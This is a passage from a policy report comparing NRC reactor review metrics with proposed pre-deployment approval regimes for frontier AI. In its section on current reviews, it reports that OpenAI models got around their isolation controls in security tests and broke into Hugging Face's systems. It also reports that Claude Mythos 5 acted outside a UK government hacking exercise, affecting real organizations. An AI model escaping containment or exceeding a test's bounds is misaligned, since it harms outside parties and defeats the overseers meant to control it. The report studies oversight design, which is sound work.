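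**Questions per application.** NRC staff asked thousands of formal questions in the older design reviews. From January to March 2026, with the Clinch River and Long Mott reviews under way, they issued none on any construction permit, according to the NRC. They may still have been asking questions informally, since audits can replace many formal questions without reducing scrutiny. A lower count could also mean a better application or a less curious reviewer. A more informative measure would be the number of questions, formal or not, that led the company to change its design or redo an analysis. A review of an unfamiliar reactor that produced no such changes would be worth re-examining.

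**Issues deferred.** A long list of open questions may mean that the staff ran out of time, or that they were unusually candid about a preliminary design. Counting the questions would also give managers a reason to call an unsolved problem resolved, as the NRC did with boron in NuScale's first design. Tracking what happens to each question later gives better evidence. If the company then has to redesign something that the staff had expected only to confirm, the original review probably gave too much assurance. This measure is slow, because many answers will come only with the operating-license application.

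**Design changes after approval.** A correction to a flaw that was visible in the original application is strong evidence that the review missed something. But companies make most changes for other reasons, such as to save money, suit a supplier or use new test results, and they are still completing the design when they receive a construction permit. Someone independent of the company would have to classify the changes, since the company could describe a safety correction as an improvement. The NRC received no requests to amend new-reactor licenses in the year to June 2026, but hardly any construction had begun.

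**Construction inspection findings.** In February 2026, the NRC issued the first manual chapters for its new program of inspecting advanced reactors during construction. Inspectors can find bad welds, wrong materials or a builder who ignores the approved plans, but they are less likely to find that the plans themselves are unsafe. The number of findings depends on how much time they spend inspecting, so the NRC should report findings per inspection hour. The same fault at several sites would be more worrying than many unrelated ones, because it could come from a shared design.

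**Formal dissents.** A dissent can be the most specific warning, because someone who knows the review explains what is wrong with it. But fear can keep reviewers from filing one. An anonymous yearly survey could ask reviewers whether they had withheld a safety concern. If more of them said yes while formal dissents fell, that would suggest the fall was due to fear rather than to fewer concerns. The NRC would also have to publish the dissents, with names removed if necessary, so that outsiders could judge management's answers.

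**ACRS disagreements.** The letters of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) are public, and its members do not report to the managers who run the reviews. If the committee finds an important problem that the staff missed, that is good evidence of a gap in their review. Agreement is weaker evidence that the review was sound, and fewer disagreements could simply mean that the committee examined less. Its role is now narrower, and it may also have less support. In March 2026 the NRC projected that the committee's office would use 15.7 full-time positions that fiscal year, a third fewer than the 23.7 in its budget.

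### The figures Congress receives

The NRC's status reports to Congress contain staffing and inspection figures, but they measure licensing performance mostly by time. The table shows the results for license amendments, which are changes to the licenses of running reactors. An "individual schedule" is the date the staff gave the owner after accepting the request.

| License amendments | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
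| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews completed | 124 | 79 |
| Met the general milestone | 98.4% | 100% |
| Met the individual schedule | 60.5% | 93.5% |
| Reviews still open at the end | 278 | 310 |

The choice of deadline greatly affects the first quarter's result. The NRC said that most of the 49 late reviews missed their individual schedules by only a few days. It also judges a review by the old, longer milestone if it accepted the request before the milestones changed. This is fair to the staff, and it had little effect from April to June, when only one completed amendment had exceeded the new 12-month limit.

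The number of open reviews is more revealing than the on-time percentages, which include only completed reviews. It rose from 192 at the end of September 2025 to 310 nine months later, an increase of 61 percent. A growing backlog shows where reviewers may be under pressure to hurry, but it is not evidence that anyone has missed a safety problem.

The NRC reported completing 100 percent of its licensing actions for new reactors on schedule from April to June, but there was only one such action. Even finishing many reviews on time would not show whether they were done well.

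### What two members of Congress asked for

On September 18, 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked the agency for information that would help fill this gap. Their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, gave the NRC 15 days to answer 17 requests about the changes it was making under Executive Order 14300.

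They asked for every formal dissent about those changes, with management's response, and for the ACRS's letters and the staff's replies. They also wanted a list of any reviews or inspections that the NRC had deferred or narrowed to make time for rewriting its rules. The list would show whether the reforms were reducing the time available for checking.

Murray and Kaptur also asked for baselines on safety performance, radiation exposure, inspection findings and licensing times. Baselines are most useful if the NRC records them before its rules change. It has already changed how it counts minor findings, so for that measure it would need to work out what the count would have been under the old threshold.

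Their most demanding request was for the circumstances or "performance thresholds" that would make the NRC reconsider or restore a rule it had dropped. Without a threshold chosen in advance, officials can dismiss almost any bad result as bad luck, and critics can treat it as proof of failure.

The Commission had addressed part of this six months earlier. In the memo *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), it instructed its staff to assess the combined effects of the inspection changes and other reforms within 24 months of the final reactor-licensing rules. The staff may also readjust inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance". The memo gives no number for "significant", and the agency that made the changes is also responsible for the assessment.

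Two years is also a short time in which to detect a change with the available measures. From a baseline of 7.4 precursors a year, the NRC could reliably detect a rise in that time only if it were at least about 70 percent. An assessment could therefore find no significant increase even if safety had declined considerably.

### Reviewing a sample again

A more direct test would be to have independent experts take a random sample of findings from the NRC's safety evaluations and check whether the evidence supports them. This would measure the quality of the reviews without waiting for anything to go wrong at a plant.

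The organizers would first publish a definition of a serious gap. It could be a finding that lacks support in the written record and would have needed new analysis, a design change or a license condition to support it. A missing page number would not count. The organizers would also publish the sampling method and what they would conclude from each possible outcome, so that nobody could change the test after seeing the results.

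Two experts would then examine each finding separately, reading the company's evidence before the NRC staff's conclusion. The staff could respond to each alleged gap, and a third expert would settle any remaining disagreement.

For the three 2026 construction permits, the experts might start with 60 findings on safety-related subjects. If 5 percent of all such findings had a serious gap, the chance that a random 60 would include none is:

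0.95^60 = 0.046, or less than 5 percent

A clean result would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 1 in 20 findings had a serious gap, provided the experts noticed every gap. If they noticed only 70 percent of them, the chance of a clean result would rise to about 12 percent. The organizers could estimate the share of gaps the experts notice by planting a few errors in copies of the documents. Findings from the same review also tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so 60 findings from three reviews are weaker evidence than 60 from separate reviews.

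To learn whether faster work had reduced quality, the experts would need to examine older reviews in the same way. New reactors are too few and too different for a precise comparison, but the NRC completed 355 license amendments in the year to June 2026. The experts could compare 140 of these with 140 similar amendments from before May 2025. That would give them a good chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent in the share of reviews with serious gaps. They should not know which reviews were recent, although dates and references in the documents might reveal it. The result would apply directly only to amendments, which are usually simpler to review than a new reactor.

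The experts should also ask separately whether the evidence for each recent finding met the rules in force at the time, and whether it would have met the rules in force before Executive Order 14300. If the evidence met only the newer rules, the NRC had lowered the standard, and if it met neither set, the staff had checked it badly. A single combined question would let each side blame the result on whichever cause it preferred.

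At 40 hours per expert, the first stage would take 4,800 hours and cost about $1.6 million at the NRC's full hourly rate, roughly a sixth of 1 percent of its yearly budget. The 280 amendments would cost another $7.5 million if each took as long. Recruiting the experts would be harder than paying for them. Retired reviewers and engineers from foreign regulators would be good candidates, as long as neither NRC managers nor reactor companies chose them.

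Experts with the same training as the original reviewers may have the same blind spots, and any panel could miss an accident that nobody has imagined. The test would still be useful, because supporters of faster licensing have no better way to show that the quality of reviews has held up, and critics would have to take seriously a finding that older, slower reviews had just as many gaps.

### A scorecard

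The scorecard below starts with the most informative measures of the new reviews. The warning signs are proposals, not NRC rules. The warning level for precursors is 22 in two years because a fleet that averaged 7.4 a year would reach it by chance only about 5 percent of the time.

| Measure | Starting point | Warning sign | Value as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent re-review | Older findings, judged the same way | Clearly more serious gaps in recent findings | High |
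| Design changes after approval | Design in the approved application | Correction of a flaw the staff could have seen | High, but slow |
| Deferred issues | Open questions in each safety evaluation | Redesign of something the staff expected only to confirm | High, but slow |
| ACRS disagreements | The committee's letters before 2025 | A serious problem the staff missed, or an unanswered objection | Medium; silence means little |
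| Formal dissents | Yearly number before May 2025, plus a staff survey | Fewer dissents while more reviewers withhold concerns | Medium, if published |
| Construction inspection | Findings per inspection hour at the first sites | The same fault at several sites | Medium for construction, low for design |
| Questions to applicants | Changes that questions caused in earlier reviews | No such changes in the review of an unfamiliar design | Low |
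| Accident precursors | 7.4 a year across the existing fleet | 22 or more in two years | Medium for existing plants, low for new ones |
| Findings at running plants | 1.6 per thousand inspection hours in 2025 | More failures that reveal themselves | Low until the NRC compares its old and new thresholds |
| Timeliness | 310 amendments open in June 2026 | A growing backlog with a high on-time rate | None for safety; useful for pressure |
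| Core damage accidents | 0.005 expected among 50 reactors in ten years | Any accident | High if one happens, almost none otherwise |

Adding these measures into one score would be a mistake, because good results on timeliness could cancel out a bad result from the re-review. A single warning sign should lead to an investigation of the reviews it concerns. If the re-review and later design changes both pointed to the same skipped step, the NRC would have good reason to restore that step without waiting for the number of precursors to rise.

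## Deadlines and independence in proposed approval systems for frontier AI

Politicians and AI companies have proposed ways for an outside reviewer to check frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few of these proposals would require pre-deployment approval, under which a developer may not release a model until a reviewer has approved it. Congress settled long ago that a reactor needs a license, so the nuclear dispute is about how quickly the NRC should decide. Whether anyone should have the power to block the release of an AI model is still undecided, and most proposals contain no deadline.

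### What the proposals would require

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Under their bill, the Department of Energy would test any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers set during training). A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

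The bill would require testing but not approval, because it sets no standard that a model must meet. The department would send the developer a report on the model's risks. A developer that had cooperated could apparently release the model whatever the report concluded, and perhaps before the tests were over. The bill sets no time limit for a review and no procedure for appeals. Its deadlines apply to the department, which would have 90 days to set up the program and 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. It is unclear how a developer could comply in the first 90 days, when the program might not yet exist.

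The bill also provides no new funding, as the blog post *Review* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2025) pointed out, and it doesn't let the department charge developers a fee. The department would have to pay for testers from its existing budget, whereas the FDA used drug companies' fees to hire more reviewers. The post also argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would be regulation in practice and would grow into formal regulation. A 2026 draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes sections with the same titles as the two main parts of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

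In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains, so a company can go ahead even if the testers object.

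The White House completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had seen it, while open-source developers were mostly left out. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government holds every company to the same standard.

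In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the tests and how much power the government would have.

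In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for an AI safety law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and government and outside testers would check models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Independent auditors would confirm that companies complied. A committee aide suggested that national security officials could test whether a model helps people build weapons, while outside groups could test whether it deceives its operators. Cantwell had not decided how to enforce the standards. Continuous testing has no end point, so a deadline would make sense only if a test result could stop a release.

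| Proposal | Reviewer | Time allowed | If the review is unfinished | Who can overrule the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | No limit | Release apparently allowed if the developer has cooperated | No need to, since the reviewer cannot refuse |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days | The company may release | The company |
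| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Not public | Not public | A federal court |
| Cantwell's principles | Government and outside testers | Continuous | Undecided | Undecided |

Other bills rely on audits, reports or emergency powers. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Another House bill would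 make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

Existing law also relies on disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company responds to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Both call for developers to document how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but neither requires an official to approve a model before release.

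In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company wrote in a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that public institutions should carry out such evaluations.

OpenAI later proposed checks during development as well. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building models beyond agreed levels of capability. The company left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass. Both details matter more than the principle, because a lenient standard would mostly give official approval to the developers' plans.

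### Who reviews frontier models now

For now, AI companies do most of the reviewing themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model runs in an isolated environment without live internet access, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order.

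These reviewers are not independent. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

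A check at the moment of release can come too late. During OpenAI's own security tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban on release would not have applied, because the bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. The duty to cooperate with testers could begin earlier, once a developer takes steps to start training.

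In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for nuclear power.

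Governments also test models, though mostly without the power to block them. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without some of the model's usual safeguards. In nine of 43 attempts, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test exposed behavior that a reviewer might not have found in the developer's paperwork, but it also caused the kind of incident that testing is meant to prevent. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

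METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has done some of the most detailed outside reviews. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

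The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They could not rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public report also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Assurance based on limited capability does not carry over to more capable models, so a reviewer would have to assess the risk again for each new model.

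METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR said much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative,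 so readers must largely trust METR's judgment of that material.

In October, before METR published those two studies, Anthropic began giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges doubts that they would meet the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. That last objection is the hardest to answer because it applies even if the reviewers are honest. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic is reassuring, but a public regulator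 would not need the company's permission to come back for another review.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that a more basic problem is the lack of a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She also argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and she wants outside investigators to publish much more evidence before anyone tries to certify compliance. If she is right, an agency that approves models could test for some dangers, such as help with weapons, but would have no accepted test for loss of control, so a deadline would force it to decide without a standard to apply.

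### The timing problem

Even with a good test, the reviewer would be examining a technology that changes quickly. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that pace continued through an 18-month review like the NRC's:

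18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings

2^5 = 32

| Length of review | Growth in the time horizon | Growth at half the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.7 times |

The measured doubling time is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. A 10 percent error would put the 18-month figure between 23 and 47. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and METR (2026) warned in January that they could be wrong by a factor of about two either way, but an error that affects all horizons equally cancels out of the ratio.

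Benchmarks may still overstate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The last column of the table allows for slower growth and still shows a nearly sixfold change over 18 months.

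Progress during the review would cause problems, although a 32-fold longer horizon doesn't mean a model is 32 times as dangerous. The model under review would not change, but by the time it was approved, rivals, including foreign or open-source developers outside the system, would have long overtaken it. The reviewer's tests might also miss what people could do with the model using newer tools. If each company submitted a new model every three months, an 18-month review would leave six of that company's models in the queue at once.

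A law that delayed only releases would also widen the gap between the models the public can use and those inside the companies. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. Eighteen months of growth at the current pace would raise that limit to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The public would still have the 27-hour model while company staff used the newer one under whatever safeguards the company chose.

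METR's recent work gives some idea of how long a careful outside review takes. It published its November assessment 113 days after the date of the models it covered, and at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon roughly doubled in between. The models had not been waiting for the result. To limit growth during a review to 50 percent, a reviewer would have to finish in about two months:

3.6 × log₂(1.5) = 2.1 months

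All of this assumes that developers keep building new models while the reviewer works. Under OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds, companies would stop at an agreed level until they had shown that their safeguards worked, so a six-month review would no longer fall behind the newest models. That would work only if every leading developer stopped, including those in other countries. A slow reviewer would also cause more delay, because one unfinished review could hold up the whole field rather than one product.

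### What each kind of clock rewards

A legislator who wants a deadline must also decide what happens when it expires. The table compares six designs, some of which can be combined.

| Design | Existing example | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic approval | US merger review, where companies can usually proceed if the waiting period ends without action | Applications that are hard to check in time |
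| Automatic refusal | None in the proposals above | Complete applications, but also reviewers who avoid deciding |
| No default | NRC reactor licensing | Whoever can better afford to wait |
| Pausable clock | The NRC's planned fixed deadlines, which stop only for "applicant failure" | Disputes over who caused a delay |
| Staged permission | Reactor construction permits and operating licenses; OpenAI's internal reviews | Early evidence, but also postponing hard questions |
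| Approval of a class | NRC design certification | Making a new model look like an approved one |

The choice between automatic approval and automatic refusal matters most for the hardest reviews, because they are the most likely to be unfinished at the deadline. Suppose 20 of 100 reviews are incomplete at the deadline, and six of those 20 models have a serious flaw. Automatic approval would release all six, while automatic refusal would block them along with the 14 sound models. If reviewers instead get another month and find five of the six flaws, they release one flawed model and delay the 14 sound ones by a month, during which the frontier horizon grows by about 21 percent. Automatic approval looks better if flawed models are as likely to be late as sound ones, but a developer with something to hide would have good reason to answer questions slowly.

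If applications are automatically refused when the deadline passes, whoever controls the reviewer's budget has unusual power. An administration that wanted to stop AI development could understaff the agency and let applications expire without having to defend any refusal. One that favored a particular company could have that company's application reviewed first and let its rivals' applications expire. Requiring written reasons for every refusal would make these tactics harder to hide.

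Having no default outcome is tolerable for reactors, since an owner who waits an extra year still gets a plant that can run for decades. For an AI developer, a delay that long may be as bad as a refusal, so a reviewer with no deadline could block a model without ever finding it unsafe. Delay also weakens the right to sue in the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, because a company could win in court only after its model had lost most of its value.

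A review clock that can be paused would suit AI if unexpected test results were grounds for pausing it. Under the NRC's definition, a result that no diligent applicant could have foreseen would not pause the clock. In AI testing such results may be the most important ones, as when Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the bounds of its exercise. A better rule would let reviewers pause the clock for new safety evidence, regardless of fault, as long as they explained in writing what they needed to find out and set a date for resuming. Without those conditions, reviewers could use trivial questions to avoid the deadline.

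Staged permission lets reviewers learn from limited use before a wider release. It can work better for AI than for reactors, because withdrawing a model that a company runs on its own computers costs far less than rebuilding a plant. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the publication stage needs the strictest review. Each stage also makes the next one harder to refuse, as with half-built reactors.

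Approving a class of models could spare reviewers from repeating work for each minor update, but the class is difficult to define. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses computing power to decide which models it covers, and changing that definition would require a new rule from the department and a joint resolution of Congress. Until the definition changed, developers who learned to build equally capable models with less computing power would escape testing.

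Similar training is also weaker evidence that two AI models will behave alike than a shared blueprint is for two reactors. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. A sensible class approval would therefore lapse if a short standard test found a new dangerous capability, even if the developer had described the model as a routine update.

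## What each side of the AI policy debate takes from the nuclear case

Both sides of the argument over AI licensing cite nuclear power. Opponents say the NRC stopped the nuclear industry. Supporters credit strict approval with keeping reactors safe, and critics of the AI industry now cite the pressure on the NRC as a warning. The two subjects also overlap because the Trump administration gives AI companies' need for electricity as a reason to approve reactors faster.

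### The agency that stopped an industry

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, said in a 2023 talk that regulating AI with the ideas behind nuclear regulation would be disastrous, according to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*. He was referring to the precautionary principle, which holds that developers should show a technology is safe before they use it. He said the principle "did not work well for the technology it was invented for".

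In a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen recalled President Nixon's plan for 1,000 nuclear plants and said the creation of the NRC "guarantees that won't happen". He wants the government to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, mostly through existing law. For example, an AI-designed drug would still need FDA approval.

The argument has two premises. The first is that an agency leans toward refusal when it must approve a technology in advance, because it takes the blame for accidents but not for lost benefits. The second is that the NRC had this incentive and stopped the growth of nuclear power. The conclusion is that an AI licensing agency would do the same to AI.

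Josiah Neeley, who works on energy policy at the free-market R Street Institute, supports the first premise, though he was discussing reactors rather than AI. In the institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, he said the NRC would not see it as a "failure of mission" if no new plant ever opened. His criticism of the agency's old incentives is fair, but Congress can change incentives, as it tried to do with the ADVANCE Act.

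The claim that the NRC stopped nuclear power is much weaker. Orders for new reactors were already slowing before 1979, when the agency was four years old. NuScale's first project lost its customers after the NRC had certified the design, and the holders of two of the three 2026 construction permits have yet to commit to building. ProPublica reports that some experts blame the slow pace on financing and on uncertainty about obtaining and disposing of fuel. The NRC did add costs through long reviews and requirements such as the aircraft-impact rule. It may also have discouraged companies from applying, though nobody can count how many. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the NRC slowed nuclear power.

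Adam Thierer, Neeley's colleague at R Street, also opposes AI licensing, but he objects to prior approval in general, so his position doesn't depend on Andreessen being right about the NRC. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls prior approval the "mother, may I" approach. An article he wrote with Neil Chilson, listed in Technology Liberation Front's *New Report* (2023), opposes an "FDA for Algorithms". His discussion of nuclear technology in R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* is about weapons treaties.

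### A single place to apply pressure

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, makes a stronger argument against a central regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He observes that AI threatens the incomes of powerful groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies. A regulator with authority over all frontier AI would give each of them one place to lobby to obstruct it. They might, for example, win a rule that a licensed professional must check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball concludes that government should instead authorize several private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

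The NRC's recent history supports Ball's premise that a central regulator attracts pressure. But since 2025 the pressure has come mainly from people who want faster approvals, not from rival industries trying to block them. Whoever controls a single approval body can use it to speed approvals or to block them. Competing private certifiers would be harder to control all at once, but a developer could look for the most lenient one. Ball recognizes this danger and proposes safeguards against it.

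Ball also gives reasons to doubt that Andreessen's approach is enough. If criminals used an AI model to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case while the developer had little duty to prevent the next. In a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball accepted that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst outcomes, because a pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damage would bankrupt the developer and leave most victims uncompensated. He still thought that prior approval of AI models should face a high burden of proof, and that the case for it had not met that burden. Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

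### The agency that kept a technology safe

Ball's opponent in the debate was Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Tegmark proposed something like an FDA for AI, with stricter requirements for more dangerous systems, and called nuclear reactors "a great example". By his account, a company must by law show that the risk of a meltdown is below 1 in 10,000 years before it starts building, but can choose its own design. Competition then rewards whoever meets the standard first. Tegmark infers that a similar rule for AI would give developers a financial reason to invest in safety.

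His description is too simple. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an NRC goal, and TerraPower received its permit before its risk assessment covered earthquakes or fires. In practice, NRC staff mostly check an application against detailed rules. Ball made a similar point in the debate, saying that regulators approve many specific claims about components and that informal guidance pushes companies toward some technologies. NuScale's 17 exemptions from rules that suited other reactors illustrate his point.

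The broader argument is that strict review gave American reactors their good safety record and could therefore make AI safe too. ProPublica writes that many experts credit rigorous regulation and an intense safety culture for the absence of a serious US accident since Three Mile Island. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who supports nuclear power, says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that the technology is safe "because we make it safe". She credits the time spent on licensing and the effort to learn from failures.

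The record is good, but it proves less than people often assume. The United States has run roughly 100 reactors for the 47 years since Three Mile Island, or about 4,700 reactor-years, without another core damage accident at a commercial plant. The chance of such a record depends on how dangerous the reactors really were:

| True core damage frequency per year | Accidents to expect | Chance of none |
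| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.47 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.047 | 95% |

The record makes it very unlikely that the average reactor was as dangerous as one in the first row, but it can't show whether the fleet beat Tegmark's standard of 1 in 10,000. It also doesn't show which part of regulation deserves the credit. Reviewers caught flaws before plants opened, such as the weak containment at Piqua. But accident precursors have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, mostly at plants that already had their licenses. Inspectors, owners and the study of past failures must account for much of that improvement. The nuclear case therefore supports continuing supervision of AI developers at least as well as it supports approval before release.

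Ball and Tegmark also disagree about whether rules should come before experience. Ball thinks standards written in advance tend to be unrealistic, and that the country usually learns from using a technology and then writes its standards. Tegmark replies that this worked for cars but fails once a single mistake would do too much harm. Nuclear power fits neither account neatly. Regulators required safeguards from the start and then rewrote their rules after accidents, which they could do because the accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation. An AI developer could follow that sequence only if its safeguards would contain the first serious failure.

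### The agency under pressure

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, sees the NRC's present troubles as a warning. Its *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, argues that AI companies' claims about their energy needs have put pressure on nuclear regulators, and that officials use an AI arms race to justify weakening the NRC's independence. It concludes that this endangers nuclear safety. In *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, the institute asks policymakers to restore that independence.

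These recommendations concern licensing reactors, not AI models. *Nuclear-Powered AI*, by Craig Martin and Mike Kelly in Just Security, argues that loosening AI, nuclear and environmental rules together multiplies the risk. Martin and Kelly expect AI companies to be the main customers for small reactors and to gain influence over the agency that licenses them. They cite the precedent of the 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes after Boeing took over part of its safety certification. The evidence on the NRC does not fully support this comparison, because NRC staff still write their own safety evaluations. Martin and Kelly accept that some reforms are necessary, but warn that moving too fast could bring lawsuits and a public backlash that delay reactors.

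The NRC's loss of independence is better documented than any loss of safety. Nobody has yet shown that its new deadlines caused a bad safety finding, and neither the drug studies nor the inquiries into older nuclear decisions measure what has happened at the NRC since 2025.

That loss is awkward for supporters of AI licensing. The NRC had a 50-year reputation and a legal limit on firing its commissioners, and the White House still took control. A new AI agency would start without that reputation, and after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling Congress probably could not protect its leaders from being fired. Opponents can fairly ask why the new agency would resist White House control any better. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to require public evidence and published votes, which do not depend on job security. But officials who fear for their jobs can still vote the way the president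 wants and publish their reasons.

### Reactors for data centers

The administration openly links faster nuclear licensing to AI. It has said that the NRC's "outdated and overly risk-averse" approach holds back reactors for energy-intensive industries, including AI, according to an opinion piece in Fierce Network. ProPublica reported that Seth Cohen, the Energy Department lawyer who helps oversee the NRC's overhaul, told a nuclear industry audience that "losing the AI war" would be like the Nazis getting the atomic bomb first.

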